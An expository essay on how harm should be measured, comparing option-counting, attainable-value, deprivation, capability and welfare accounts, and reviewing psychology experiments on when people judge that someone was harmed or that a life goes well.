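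Sen and Nussbaum worried about adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they cannot have. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen pointed to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers did, although Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier.

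Adaptive preferences are a problem for a welfare account based on satisfied desires, and equally for attainable value when it depends on a person's current goals. If a woman whose family forbids her to work stops wanting a job, the ban no longer harms her by either measure. Anyone could then reduce the harm of a restriction by persuading people not to mind it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a way people might try to protect themselves from the harm of death, which is to give up every desire that death could thwart. Instead of wanting a project to succeed, a person would want it to succeed if she lives. But she would also have to avoid desires whose fulfilment would have been good for her, and so would do herself much of the harm she feared from death.

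Not every such change in preferences is a loss. A painter who goes blind may come to love music, and it would be presumptuous to tell her that her new preferences do not count. Elster thought it mattered whether a person had changed her own desires deliberately or without noticing, but this is hard to establish in a particular case. Measuring harm by the number of options a person has avoids the problem, because that number does not depend on what she wants.

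### How to rank sets of options

Counting may look too crude to take seriously. But Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative. The axioms apply to any transitive ranking of non-empty sets of options by the freedom they offer:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
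2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove a shared option from both, their ranking does not change.

The proof uses *A* ~ *B* to mean that two sets offer the same freedom and *A* > *B* to mean that the first offers more. By the first axiom, {*a*} ~ {*c*}. Adding *b* to both gives {*a*, *b*} ~ {*c*, *b*}. This swaps *a* for *c* without changing the amount of freedom, and adding more options one at a time allows the same swap in a set of any size. Repeated swaps can turn any set into any other of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer the same freedom.

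By the second axiom, {*a*, *b*} > {*a*}. Adding the same further options to both sides shows that removing an option from a set always reduces the freedom it offers. Since sets of the same size offer equal freedom, a set with *n* + 1 options offers more than any set with *n*, and by transitivity a larger set always offers more than a smaller one. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of options.

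Pattanaik and Xu saw this as a kind of impossibility result rather than a recommendation, because counting has consequences that are hard to believe. Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only by blue car. They have equal freedom by the first axiom. If each also gets a red car, they are still equal by the third axiom, although the first can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of her car. The red car should add almost nothing to the second commuter's freedom, since it is nearly identical to the blue one.

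Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find which is responsible. If the second requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the axioms allow just one other ranking, which treats all sets as equal. If the third covers adding options but not removing them, the axioms also allow rankings that count options up to some limit, such as five, and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings distinguishes a train from a red car. Foster concludes that the crucial axiom is the first, which treats being able only to starve as no worse than being able only to eat.

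The usual way to account for the quality of options is to rank a set of them by its best member. On this measure, called attainable value, options the person would not choose add nothing. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On this measure, a society where that is the only career open to her is as good for her as one where she can also teach or practise law.

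Other options become useful if Jill is unsure what she will want. Foster describes a ranking in which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might have. This leaves many pairs of sets unranked. Foster credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with an extension that ranks all sets by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of each set's best option across those preferences.

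Averaging works well in the commuter's case. Suppose she has a blue car worth 10 to her, but there is a one in five chance that she will come to hate driving, which would make any car worth 0. A train is worth 8 to her either way. With only the blue car, the expected value of her best option is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adding a train raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, while adding a red car makes no difference if she never cares about colour, and very little if she might care slightly. But averaging requires someone to supply all the values and probabilities, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

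Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, try to stay closer to counting options. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce a person's freedom, for instance because it is the best option under some preference a reasonable person might have. To compare two sets of options, they pool the sets, find the essential options in the pool, and see which set contributed more of them. But if one reasonable person might prefer a red car and another a blue one, both cars are essential and count in full, so the problem of near-identical options remains.

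Their ranking can also form a cycle. Suppose job *x* is so good that it makes jobs *y*, *z* and *w* inessential whenever it is available, while jobs *u* and *v* are essential alongside any of them. Then {*y*, *z*, *w*} ranks above {*u*, *v*} by three essential jobs to two, {*u*, *v*} ranks above {*x*} by two to one, and {*x*} ranks above {*y*, *z*, *w*} by one to none. A worker who moved through the three sets in that order and back to the first would lose freedom at every step. If each loss were a harm, she would have suffered three harms and be no worse off than when she started.

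### Verdicts on six cases

The following cases separate the accounts more sharply than death does:

- **Pain.** A man resting on his day off has a sharp headache for ten minutes. It does not keep him from anything.
- **Locked room.** In an example from John Locke, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and never tries to leave.
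- **Unwelcome option.** A dying patient who wants to live gains the legal right to euthanasia, and now feels that she has to justify staying alive.
- **Lost job.** Mara is about to get the best job open to her when a better candidate applies and gets it instead.
- **Newborn.** A healthy newborn dies painlessly.
- **Mouse.** A mouse has a constant ache but can do everything it could do before.

The table uses a counterfactual baseline, which compares how a person fares after an event with how they would have fared without it. For attainable value, it uses the narrow reading and the person's present goals. It measures capability by Nussbaum's list and welfare by the person's feelings.

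| Case | Number of options | Attainable value | Deprivation | Capability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | No harm | No harm | Doubtful | Harm | Harm |
| Locked room | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Unwelcome option | Benefit | Harm if her other options get worse | Harm if she loses other goods | Depends on the pressure | Harm |
| Lost job | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm if similar work is open | Harm |
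| Newborn | Very great harm | Slight harm | Very great harm | Harm | Very great harm |
| Mouse | No harm | No harm | Doubtful | Harm if the list extends to animals | Harm |

The headache counts against the narrow reading, as does a migraine on a day with nothing planned. Defenders of that reading also cannot easily explain why patients want an anaesthetic. A patient who sleeps through an operation gives up whatever she could have done awake, even if that is only talking to the surgeon, and on the narrow reading she gains nothing from the absence of pain. The deprivation account also has some difficulty with suffering, because it mainly explains why losing good things is bad. Its defenders normally add a welfare account on which pain is bad in itself. Burri does much the same, treating people both as agents who mind having their projects thwarted and as creatures who mind being punched on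 the nose.

Locke used the example of a man locked in a room where he wants to stay and talk to argue that someone can stay voluntarily without being free to leave. The prisoner has fewer options, but he keeps the best one, which is to stay and talk. A defender of attainable value can still count the imprisonment as a harm by including in the average the possibility that he might have wanted to leave. This explains why locking the door was bad for him in prospect, but it is less convincing the next morning, when everybody knows that he never wanted to go. A welfare theorist can say that his captor wronged him without harming him, as with Ripstein's trespasser. Courts, however, have had to decide whether people who did not mind or notice their detention should receive damages.

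David Velleman raised the problem of the unwelcome option in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). Before the law lets a patient choose to die, she is alive by default and nobody expects her to give a reason for living. Afterwards she can choose to live or die, but she can no longer stay alive without having chosen to. Gerald Dworkin had argued more generally, in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), that choices bring burdens, including the effort of deciding, responsibility for the result, and pressure from other people to choose as they would like.

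An extra option can therefore lower attainable value. If living by default was worth 10 to the patient and living under pressure is worth 7, her best outcome has fallen by 3, even though she has one more option than before. On the narrow reading, this loss counts to the extent that the pressure takes away her abilities, as it would if her family stopped helping her, but not if she only feels like a burden, which is a kind of distress. Foster notes that his argument for larger sets of options assumes that the added options have positive value and that the drawbacks of deciding do not outweigh the benefits, but either assumption could be false in this case.

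Nearly every account implies that the better candidate's application harmed Mara, although many people would hesitate to say so. In *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, Hanna (2015) thinks such hesitation is often a mistake. In one example, Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin and intends to give them to him, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Hanna argues that if the Joker's interference harms Robin, so does Batman's change of mind, because Robin misses the same benefit either way. People are readier to see harm in the Joker's part because they disapprove of it. On this view, Mara has been harmed, and the case looks harmless because nobody treated her unfairly. Johansson and Risberg likewise list losing one's job among the standard harms, except where keeping it would have been pointless.

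Mara's case is harder for the counterfactual baseline if two better candidates apply. If either had not applied, the other would have got the job, so neither application alone made a difference to Mara. Hanna's solution is that each application was harmful in one respect, because together they kept Mara from getting the job. Anyone who measures harm by lost options needs a similar rule. Otherwise, two people who each close the same option will both appear to have had no effect.

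The newborn's death is a very great harm if we count her possible futures, but a slight one if we count only her present goals. A defender of the option-based account must choose between these answers, and the choice also affects adults. Burri describes an old woman who has no plans left but still enjoys her morning tea, the view from her window, and the cat on her lap. Burri thinks death would not be bad for the woman as an agent, though it would deprive her of these pleasures. If we say she has the goal of enjoying tomorrow's tea, we can treat her death as a loss of attainable value, but then we should also grant the mouse the goal of not aching, which brings back the broad reading.

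Counting abilities would not settle what animals can lose either, because an inability can matter to one species and not to another. Nagel remarks that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for people if everyone were naturally blind.

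## Experiments on when people say someone was harmed

Moral psychologists have studied harm mostly to explain why people judge some acts to be wrong. Their experiments therefore tend to involve a culprit, and they usually ask about harm in terms of suffering. Much of this large literature is hard to use here, because a participant's report that a victim suffered doesn't show whether the participant would also count losing an ability as harm.

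### An agent, a victim and some damage

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality is the best-known attempt to explain moral judgment in terms of harm. They propose that people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient", meaning whoever the act affects. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Schein and Gray think that broken norms and bad feelings matter too, but that harm separates immoral acts from merely rude or disgusting ones. In one of their examples, people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. They judge that he did something immoral, although "gish" is an invented verb and they don't know what it means.

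The girl's tears are the only evidence of damage, and nothing suggests that she lost an ability. Schein and Gray say little about what damage consists of. They list physical destruction, mental suffering and spiritual defilement as forms of damage, and describe victims as "vulnerable feelers". They also quote a dictionary definition under which harm can leave someone "less valuable, successful, etc." That would cover many lost abilities, but they quote the definition because it leaves out the agent.

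Some experiments use a definition of harm that covers only damage someone causes intentionally, though the researchers accept that falls and natural disasters are harmful in the everyday sense. If Mara lost her job because a flood closed her workplace, she would not have been harmed under this definition. These experiments are therefore about a kind of act, whereas the option-based account is about what happens to the victim, whatever the cause.

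The cases psychologists use to represent harm also tend to involve pain. One popular set includes an adult who sticks a pin into a child's hand, and another includes a woman who throws her cat across the room. People reliably condemn both acts, but they could be reacting to the pain, the risk of injury or the cruelty.

Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward applied the theory to "harmless" wrongs, acts that many people condemn although they seem to hurt nobody, such as unusual sexual acts in private. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued that people condemn such acts by intuition and look for a victim afterwards to justify themselves. Gray, Schein and Ward responded in 2014 with five studies. In one, participants who were asked about victims saw them in these acts. Two more measured whether the acts brought ideas of harm to mind, and the last two measured whether thinking about the acts led participants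 to perceive more suffering. Gray, Schein and Ward concluded that people see harm in such acts automatically.

Whether participants see a victim, think of harm or perceive suffering is a poor measure of whether they see a loss of ability to pursue goals. A participant who sees a victim in a private sexual act might be imagining shame, damnation or a ruined chance of marriage. Only the last is clearly a lost option, and the five studies could not distinguish it from the other two.

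*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same school, reports twelve studies of who people assume is especially vulnerable to victimisation, harm and mistreatment. The researchers sort possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and groups that oppress them, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. When the researchers changed these assumptions experimentally, moral judgments changed too.

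Someone designing a penalty for harm could learn from this research that people will disagree about whose losses matter most. But two people can agree that a refugee is vulnerable while one thinks of hunger and the other of closed borders. And people who think God can be mistreated probably don't worry that God will lose any abilities.

### Harmful acts that people do not condemn

Another group of psychologists thinks that dyadic morality gives harm too large a role. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, argued that earlier researchers had failed to separate harm from injustice. In one of their four studies, participants recalled wrongs from their everyday lives and rated each on ten dimensions. According to Piazza and Sousa's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, harm meant causing pain or reducing well-being,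 while injustice covered how unfair, unjust, dishonest and selfish the act was. Participants' judgments of how wrong the acts were were tied mainly to their ratings of injustice, and less to their ratings of harm. The researchers then gave American and Greek participants a fixed set of ten wrongful acts and found similar results, although harm was important for some of the acts and impurity also mattered.

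People who call an act unjust also call it wrong, which is not very surprising because the words are close in meaning. The finding also has little bearing on lost options. If a rival lies to get your promotion, you have lost an option, but a participant could record this only as unfairness or reduced well-being. It is therefore unclear how many of the injustice ratings, if any, were due to loss of ability.

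Royzman and Borislow collected examples of harm that people do not consider morally wrong. In one, a boxer hits his opponent to win a competition. In another, a woman breaks up with her boyfriend to have more time for her career. Participants agreed that these people had put their own interests first, but denied that they had done anything morally wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that no single template links harm to wrongdoing.

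Kürthy and Sousa replied that Royzman and Borislow had not measured perceived injustice. They rewrote four of the cases so that each had a fair and an unfair version, and had 888 people read one version each. In one case, Mark, who runs a small company, decides not to renew two employees' contracts. In the fair version, the company is struggling, the two are its least experienced staff, and letting them go will make it profitable. In the unfair version, the company is already very successful, the two have worked exceptionally hard, and Mark will gain only a little. More people judged his decision wrong in the unfair version. The difference between versions was moderate for Mark's case (a correlation of 0.29 between version and judgment, where 1 would be a perfect match) and very large for the case of a boxer who won with an illegal punch (0.84).

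The employees lose the same jobs in both versions, so the size of the loss cannot explain why people judged Mark differently. This resembles Perry's comparison between the abducted contestant and the cancelled pageant, except that Perry asked about harm and Kürthy and Sousa asked about wrongness. Their only question about harm was whether Mark could foresee that the two employees would feel distressed, so they treated harm as feeling bad even in a story about losing a job.

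Royzman and Borislow replied that their own theory, the Database of Exemplars, can account for all the results that Kürthy and Sousa think favour an explanation based on injustice. Both sides accept that people can recognise a harm without condemning it, as when a boxer bruises an opponent, so researchers who ask only whether an act was wrong will miss such harms.

### Minds that feel and minds that plan

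If people judge harm by lost ability, they might think that beings with more abilities have more to lose, and so show more moral concern for beings that think and plan than for beings that only feel. Psychologists have tested something close to this by asking which mental capacities lead people to show moral concern for a being.

Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people online to compare the minds of human and nonhuman characters. The answers varied along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger and pain, and agency is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control. The researchers connect experience with moral rights and agency with moral responsibility. People see a puppy as having a good deal of experience and little agency, so on this view they would think it wrong to hurt the puppy but would not blame it for biting.

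Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found instead that experience and agency each independently affected whether people in their experiments thought a being had moral standing. They suggest this explains why philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure and pain or on more complex thought. Their result fits the option-based account better, because people gave some weight to what a being can do.

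Mental capacities only partly explain how much weight people give an individual. In six studies with 2,217 participants, *Humans First* found that most people put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Other things being equal, participants still gave more weight to individuals with higher capacities.

All of this concerns who can be wronged or harmed, not what harm consists of. Someone who cares about dogs because dogs can feel may still think that a dog with a missing leg is worse off mainly because it cannot run. Likewise, someone who cares about people because they can plan may think that causing them pain is the worst thing to do to them.

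### Torture and painless killing

Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) came closer to comparing pain with lost ability in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*. They asked 149 people in the United States and Canada to imagine two people who act for fun. One shoots random victims in the head, killing them instantly and painlessly. The other captures random victims, tortures them for a short time and lets them go. Half the participants read about human victims and half about animals. All participants rated which act was morally worse, from 1 (torture much worse) to 7 (killing much worse).

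The average was 3.00 for animals and 4.53 for humans, with 4 as the midpoint. People thought torture was worse than killing for animals, but that killing was somewhat worse than torture for humans. On the narrow reading, killing should be far worse in both cases, since a victim who survives a short period of torture may recover most of their abilities.

The modest preference for sparing human lives disappeared when the victims became more specific. In the next experiment, 161 British students compared torture with killing for 11 kinds of animal and 11 kinds of human. They judged torture worse for every animal and for seven of the humans, including a baby, an athlete, a bus driver and "you", the participant. Their judgments of torture and killing did not clearly differ for a doctor, a teacher, an accountant and a chief executive. Myers and colleagues suggest that a particular person's suffering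 is easier to imagine than that of "a human being".

The students also rated how well each victim could think and how much each could feel. They leaned further towards killing as the worse act the more they thought a victim could think and plan, and further towards torture the more they thought it could feel. This partly supports the option-based account, because a being with plans loses more of them by dying. But the students rated themselves among the most capable of the human victims and still thought torturing them would be worse than killing them.

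The support became weaker when Myers and colleagues tested killing and torture separately. They gave 163 students pairs of victims, such as a cow and an octopus. Some students saw only killings and others only torture. For each pair, they chose which act was worse, which criminal was more evil, which to stop and which to punish more. The victim's capacity to feel predicted how strongly students condemned both killing and torture, but its capacity to plan predicted neither. If people objected to killing because it ends what the victim can do, the capacity to plan should have mattered most to the students who judged only killings.

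*Reacting to Wrongdoers* (Myers, 2022), an earlier doctoral thesis, describes another experiment in which the victim's capacity to plan made no difference. Each of 200 people compared torturing and killing one victim, either a professor, a person with a disability, a cow or an orangutan. On average, they judged torture worse in all four cases. With only four victims, an effect of planning would have been hard to detect. It was also hard to detect in the experiment with pairs, because students who thought a species could plan usually thought it could feel as well (the correlation was 0.82).

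There are other reasons not to treat torture as only pain and killing as only loss of ability. Killing deprives the victim of years of pleasure, so participants who think it worse may be relying on the deprivation account. Torture involves captivity and could leave lasting injuries, so it may also reduce the victim's abilities. Participants judged which act was morally worse, so they may have been reacting to the torturer's cruelty rather than to the harm. Both culprits act for fun, but the torturer has to watch the victim suffer.

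None of the experiments described so far varies pain and lost ability independently, but a simple experiment could. Participants would read about a patient who has an operation on her hand in which nobody makes a mistake, then rate how much harm she suffered. In one version she recovers completely. In another she has a month of pain that does not stop her from doing anything. In a third she has no pain but permanently loses the ability to spread her fingers wide, and in a fourth she has both the pain and the loss.

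Adding the pain should make no difference on the narrow reading, nor should adding the loss on a welfare account based on feelings, as long as she does not mind it. The experimenter could then make her a pianist in half of the stories and uninterested in music in the other half. If people saw as much harm to the woman who would never have used the ability as to the pianist, that would be evidence that they count lost options rather than the goods she would actually have had. Because the stories have no culprit, nobody's cruelty or unfairness could affect the answers.

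### Restrictions on personal choice

People object to losing options even when nobody is in pain. The developmental psychologist Larry Nucci found that children and adolescents regard some matters, such as their choice of friends, as their own business. They distinguish these from moral matters, such as hitting, and from conventions, such as school rules. Nucci argues that children need an area of personal choice to develop a sense of themselves as individuals. His argument is close to Raz's view of autonomy.

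However, a child who says her mother has no right to choose her friends is making a claim about authority, and may not think the interference harms her. She may also expect it to make her unhappy, in which case her objection would fit a welfare account equally well.

In 2012, Ravi Iyer and colleagues reported a large online survey that included 11,994 self-described libertarians. Compared with liberals and conservatives, libertarians gave more weight to individual liberty and less to every other moral principle, including concern about harm. If people think of lost freedom as a harm, those who care most about freedom should also care a great deal about harm. The survey can't test this well, because psychologists measure concern about harm mainly with questions about suffering and cruelty to the weak. A libertarian who thinks that a curfew does serious harm could express that view only in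 answers about liberty.

The survey makes it unlikely that everyone gives lost options the same weight. A penalty that matched how bad the average person thinks a restriction is could still be much too low for a libertarian.

### Dictator games and the non-identity problem

The philosophers Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner asked people directly about harm after a game played for real money. They were interested in the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government uses up natural resources instead of conserving them. Over many decades, the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 are different from those who would have lived under the other policy. They inherit a badly damaged environment, but if the government had conserved resources, they would never have existed.

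The counterfactual comparative account implies that the choice harmed none of the people of 2200, provided that their lives are worth living, because none of them would have been better off otherwise. Yet the choice seems wrong, and the obvious explanation is that it harmed them. Measuring harm by options instead of welfare does not solve the problem. These people have fewer options than another population would have had, but they would have had none themselves if the choice had been different. Comparing their condition with their own past does not help either, since they had no earlier condition from which to decline. Some philosophers respond with an account that uses no baseline, such as Shiffrin's.

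Most philosophers who write about the problem find such choices just as wrong as choices that affect the same people either way. Kopec and Bruner had noticed that many of their students disagreed. To test whether the public agrees with the students, they used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. In the ordinary version, a dictator had one dollar and could give any part of it to a single recipient, in steps of ten cents.

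In the non-identity version, each dictator had eleven possible recipients, and the researchers had assigned each one a different amount, from nothing to the whole dollar. By choosing an amount, the dictator also chose who would receive it. A recipient assigned ten cents could never have received more, because a more generous dictator would have given the money to someone else. The ten people who weren't chosen did an unrelated survey and never learned about the game. Everyone also received a 50-cent participation fee.

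| | Ordinary game | Non-identity game |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 177 | 176 |
| Possible recipients | 177 | 1,936 |
| Average transfer | 23.8 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Dictators who gave nothing | 56 | 81 |
| Dictators who split the dollar equally | 38 | 21 |
| Dictators who said their transfer harmed the recipient | 19% | 8% |
| Recipients who said the transfer harmed them | 31% | 16% |
| Players who said that giving nothing harms the recipient | 45% | 19% |

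Dictators gave about a third less in the non-identity game than in the ordinary game, yet players were much less likely to say that anyone was harmed. Many players seem to have asked whether the recipient could have done better, which is the test in the counterfactual account. In the ordinary game, a recipient who gets nothing still has the participation fee and is no worse off than before, so the 45 per cent who saw harm in giving nothing were probably comparing it with what the dictator could have given.

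The other 55 per cent did not see harm in giving nothing, although the recipient would have been better off with some of the dollar. They may have been using the past baseline, or they may think that harming a person takes more than failing to benefit them. They were probably not just excusing their own meanness, because recipients gave similar answers (48 per cent of recipients saw harm, against 43 per cent of dictators).

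The games are better evidence about the baseline people use to judge harm than about the kind of loss they count as harm. Money is useful for almost any goal, so withholding it reduces what a recipient can do and probably also how well off they are. A player who sees harm in a transfer of nothing could therefore be judging by lost options or by lost welfare. It is also debatable whether the recipient ever had an option to lose. Nothing a recipient did could have affected the dictator's choice, whereas Perry's contestant could have entered the pageant by turning up.

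Kopec and Bruner acknowledge that their experiment is limited as a model of the non-identity problem. All eleven possible recipients exist whatever the dictator does, and losing a few cents is very different from inheriting a ruined environment. People might care more about harm to future generations when the stakes are higher.

It is hard to explain why the 19 per cent saw harm in giving nothing in the non-identity game. That recipient lost nothing, could not have received anything, and was not in a bad condition, so there was no harm under either comparison or under Shiffrin's approach. Some of these players may have used the word to criticise a selfish choice. Kopec and Bruner suggest that most people may have no single test for harm, and may respond to different features of a case depending on the context.

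## Experiments on what makes a life go worse

On the welfare account, an event harms someone by making their life go worse, so what people count as harm should depend partly on what they think makes a life go well. Experimenters have mostly tested the account's three main versions. Hedonism measures well-being by pleasure and pain, desire theory measures it by satisfied desires, and objectivism measures it by a list of goods that count whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

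None of these theories is about open options, although an objectivist could count freedom among the things that make a life go well. Evidence against hedonism may therefore support desire theory or objectivism without supporting the option-based account.

### Miserable in Paris

Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, set the three theories against one another in two online experiments. In one, 1,253 people each read a single story about Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer, and rated how well his life went for him from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). Each set of stories varied one thing and held the other two steady. Richard the painter might be world-famous and happy, world-famous and indifferent, or world-famous and sad all his life. In another set he was always happy, but his work was celebrated, average or unknown. In a third he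 had always wanted to paint, had no particular ambition, or had wanted to be an athlete instead. The average ratings, across all three professions, were:

| What varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Achievement | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Feelings, achievement and desires all made a difference. But harm is a loss, so the drop from the middle column to the low one matters most here. Sadness lowered Richard's score by nearly two points, and poor achievement lowered it by half a point. Having wanted a different career did not lower it, compared with having wanted none. This favours feelings, with some support for achievement and very little for desires. The effect of sadness may be inflated because the unhappy painter also feels that he never lived up to his promise, which is a failure as well as a bad feeling.

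In the other experiment, 1,128 people read about someone who did well by one theory and badly by another. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is cheerful all day, but still wishes she were a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris, as she always wanted, but is miserable. Bronsteen and colleagues wrote similar stories about a doctor and a chief executive, and others that contrasted happiness with success. On average, people rated characters 5.6 if they were happy without having what they wanted, and 3.7 if they had what they wanted but were unhappy. Happy but unsuccessful characters averaged 5.0, and successful but unhappy ones averaged 3.9.

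The case of the Jenny who lives in Paris is hard to explain with the option-based account. She has reached her main goal and would still choose this life over any other, so on the narrow reading it is hard to see how her attainable value could be much higher. Yet people rated lives like hers below the midpoint of the scale.

Bronsteen and colleagues could not be sure that their happy characters were as happy as their satisfied characters were satisfied, and a mismatch would make the comparison unfair. They put more trust in a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts the ratings while holding the others fixed. In the stories that set happiness against desires, the character's perceived happiness had a weight of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for success and 0.09 for getting what they wanted. In the stories that set happiness against success, the weights were 0.57 for happiness,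 0.20 for success and 0.41 for getting what they wanted.

These averages do not measure what share of people hold each theory. An average of 3.7 could come from people who all give some weight to everything, or from a mixture of strict hedonists and people who care mainly about success. David Bourget and David Chalmers did measure such shares among philosophers. In their survey, which allowed more than one answer, 13 per cent accepted hedonism, 19 per cent desire theory and 53 per cent an objective list. Philosophers who appeal to what seems obvious about well-being may therefore be poor guides to what the public thinks.

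The stories also leave out what else Jenny could do, such as whether a company in Paris would still take her. An experiment could describe a Jenny who is happy at home and never meant to leave, and then tell readers that the company had stopped hiring. If that lowered their ratings, it would be evidence that people value options even when those options make no difference to feelings, desires or achievements.

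### Happy but deceived

The usual example of an unfelt harm is Nagel's betrayed man, who never discovers what his friends say about him. Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested a similar case on the public in *Happiness and well-being*. A man is cheerful and satisfied with his life, but only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned about the deception. Learning about it made little difference to whether they called him happy, but had a larger negative effect on their ratings of how well he was doing and whether his life was good or enviable.

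Even so, the man's state of mind affected all of these ratings much more than the deception did. Kneer and Haybron then combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind, and again found that state of mind mattered far more, although circumstances had a sizeable effect. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited* describes an earlier, smaller study by Haybron that found a sharper contrast. People judged that a man who was deluded about his catastrophic life was happy but did not have well-being.

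These results suggest that feelings are the main part of well-being but not all of it. They do not show what else matters. The deceived man wants his family to love him, and they do not. He also lacks love, which is on most objective lists, and he is probably less able to call on his family for help than he thinks. Only the last is a lost option, and participants may not have thought of it.

Answers about unfelt harm may also be unstable. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers describes asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make their lives go better or worse if they never experience its effects. They answered confidently, then often contradicted themselves when he asked about being insulted behind their backs.

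Moral approval can also affect people's answers. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues found that people rated characters who led morally good lives as happier than characters who felt just as good while doing terrible things, such as a nurse who enjoys poisoning children. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reply that people still rated the wicked characters as clearly happy, and may have suspected that these characters were secretly disturbed.

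Kneer and Haybron later tested cases of wrongdoing that the surrounding society accepted, such as owning slaves in the American South in the early 1800s. About three quarters of their 283 participants thought the wrongdoer was as happy, and doing as well, as a decent man with the same feelings. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* reports that most of them also thought he led a less good life. The phrase "good life" seems to include moral praise, so "doing well" is a better guide to what people might count as harm.

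### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In a later version, you would stay connected for life and forget that you had chosen to, and nobody would need your help because everyone else could plug in too. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

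Someone might refuse to enter the tank because she could only feel as if she were climbing a mountain, not actually climb one, and that reason would support the option-based account. But she might also refuse because she would lose her friends, the life she is used to, and any true idea of where she is. Later experimenters changed the story to find out which of these losses people mind. The table combines results reported in Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Weijers's *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

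| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Enter the machine in a shorter version of the story | 29% |
| Take an "experience pill" instead | 53% |
| Stay in a machine rather than leave for a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Stay in a machine rather than leave for a rich life in Monaco | 50% |
| A stranger should choose a machine that is much more enjoyable than reality | 55% |
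| A stranger should choose a machine that is only as enjoyable as reality | 10% |
| Enter a machine while friends and family stay outside | 42% |
| Enter a machine after friends and family have entered their own | 68% |

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Few people would leave for a life in prison. But half of the participants also turned down a life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, even though it was real and probably more pleasant.

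De Brigard explained this by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people prefer whatever life they already have, their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is weak evidence that they value reality. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people dislike risk. But his original experiments were small, with about 24 students reading each story. Basil Smith doubts that the preference is irrational, since a person who unplugs loses everyone she knows and may have good reason to mind.

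Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Participants said which life would be best for him from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and a small majority chose the machine.

The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original story. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris's having no single status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the life they have. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. On these figures, status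 quo bias explains between 12 and 24 points of the difference. It leaves much unexplained, since 45 per cent still chose reality for Boris although he would enjoy it much less.

Other refusals are hard to interpret. According to the encyclopedia, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's experiment ignored the terms of the story when they gave their reasons. Some worried, for instance, that the machine would not work properly.

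Rowland thought Weijers had made the machine so much more pleasant that someone who values both pleasure and reality might still choose it for Boris. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. The encyclopedia objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Hedonists with no preference should also have split roughly evenly between the two options. Rowland's result is good evidence that people care about reality when pleasure is equal, though it cannot show how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

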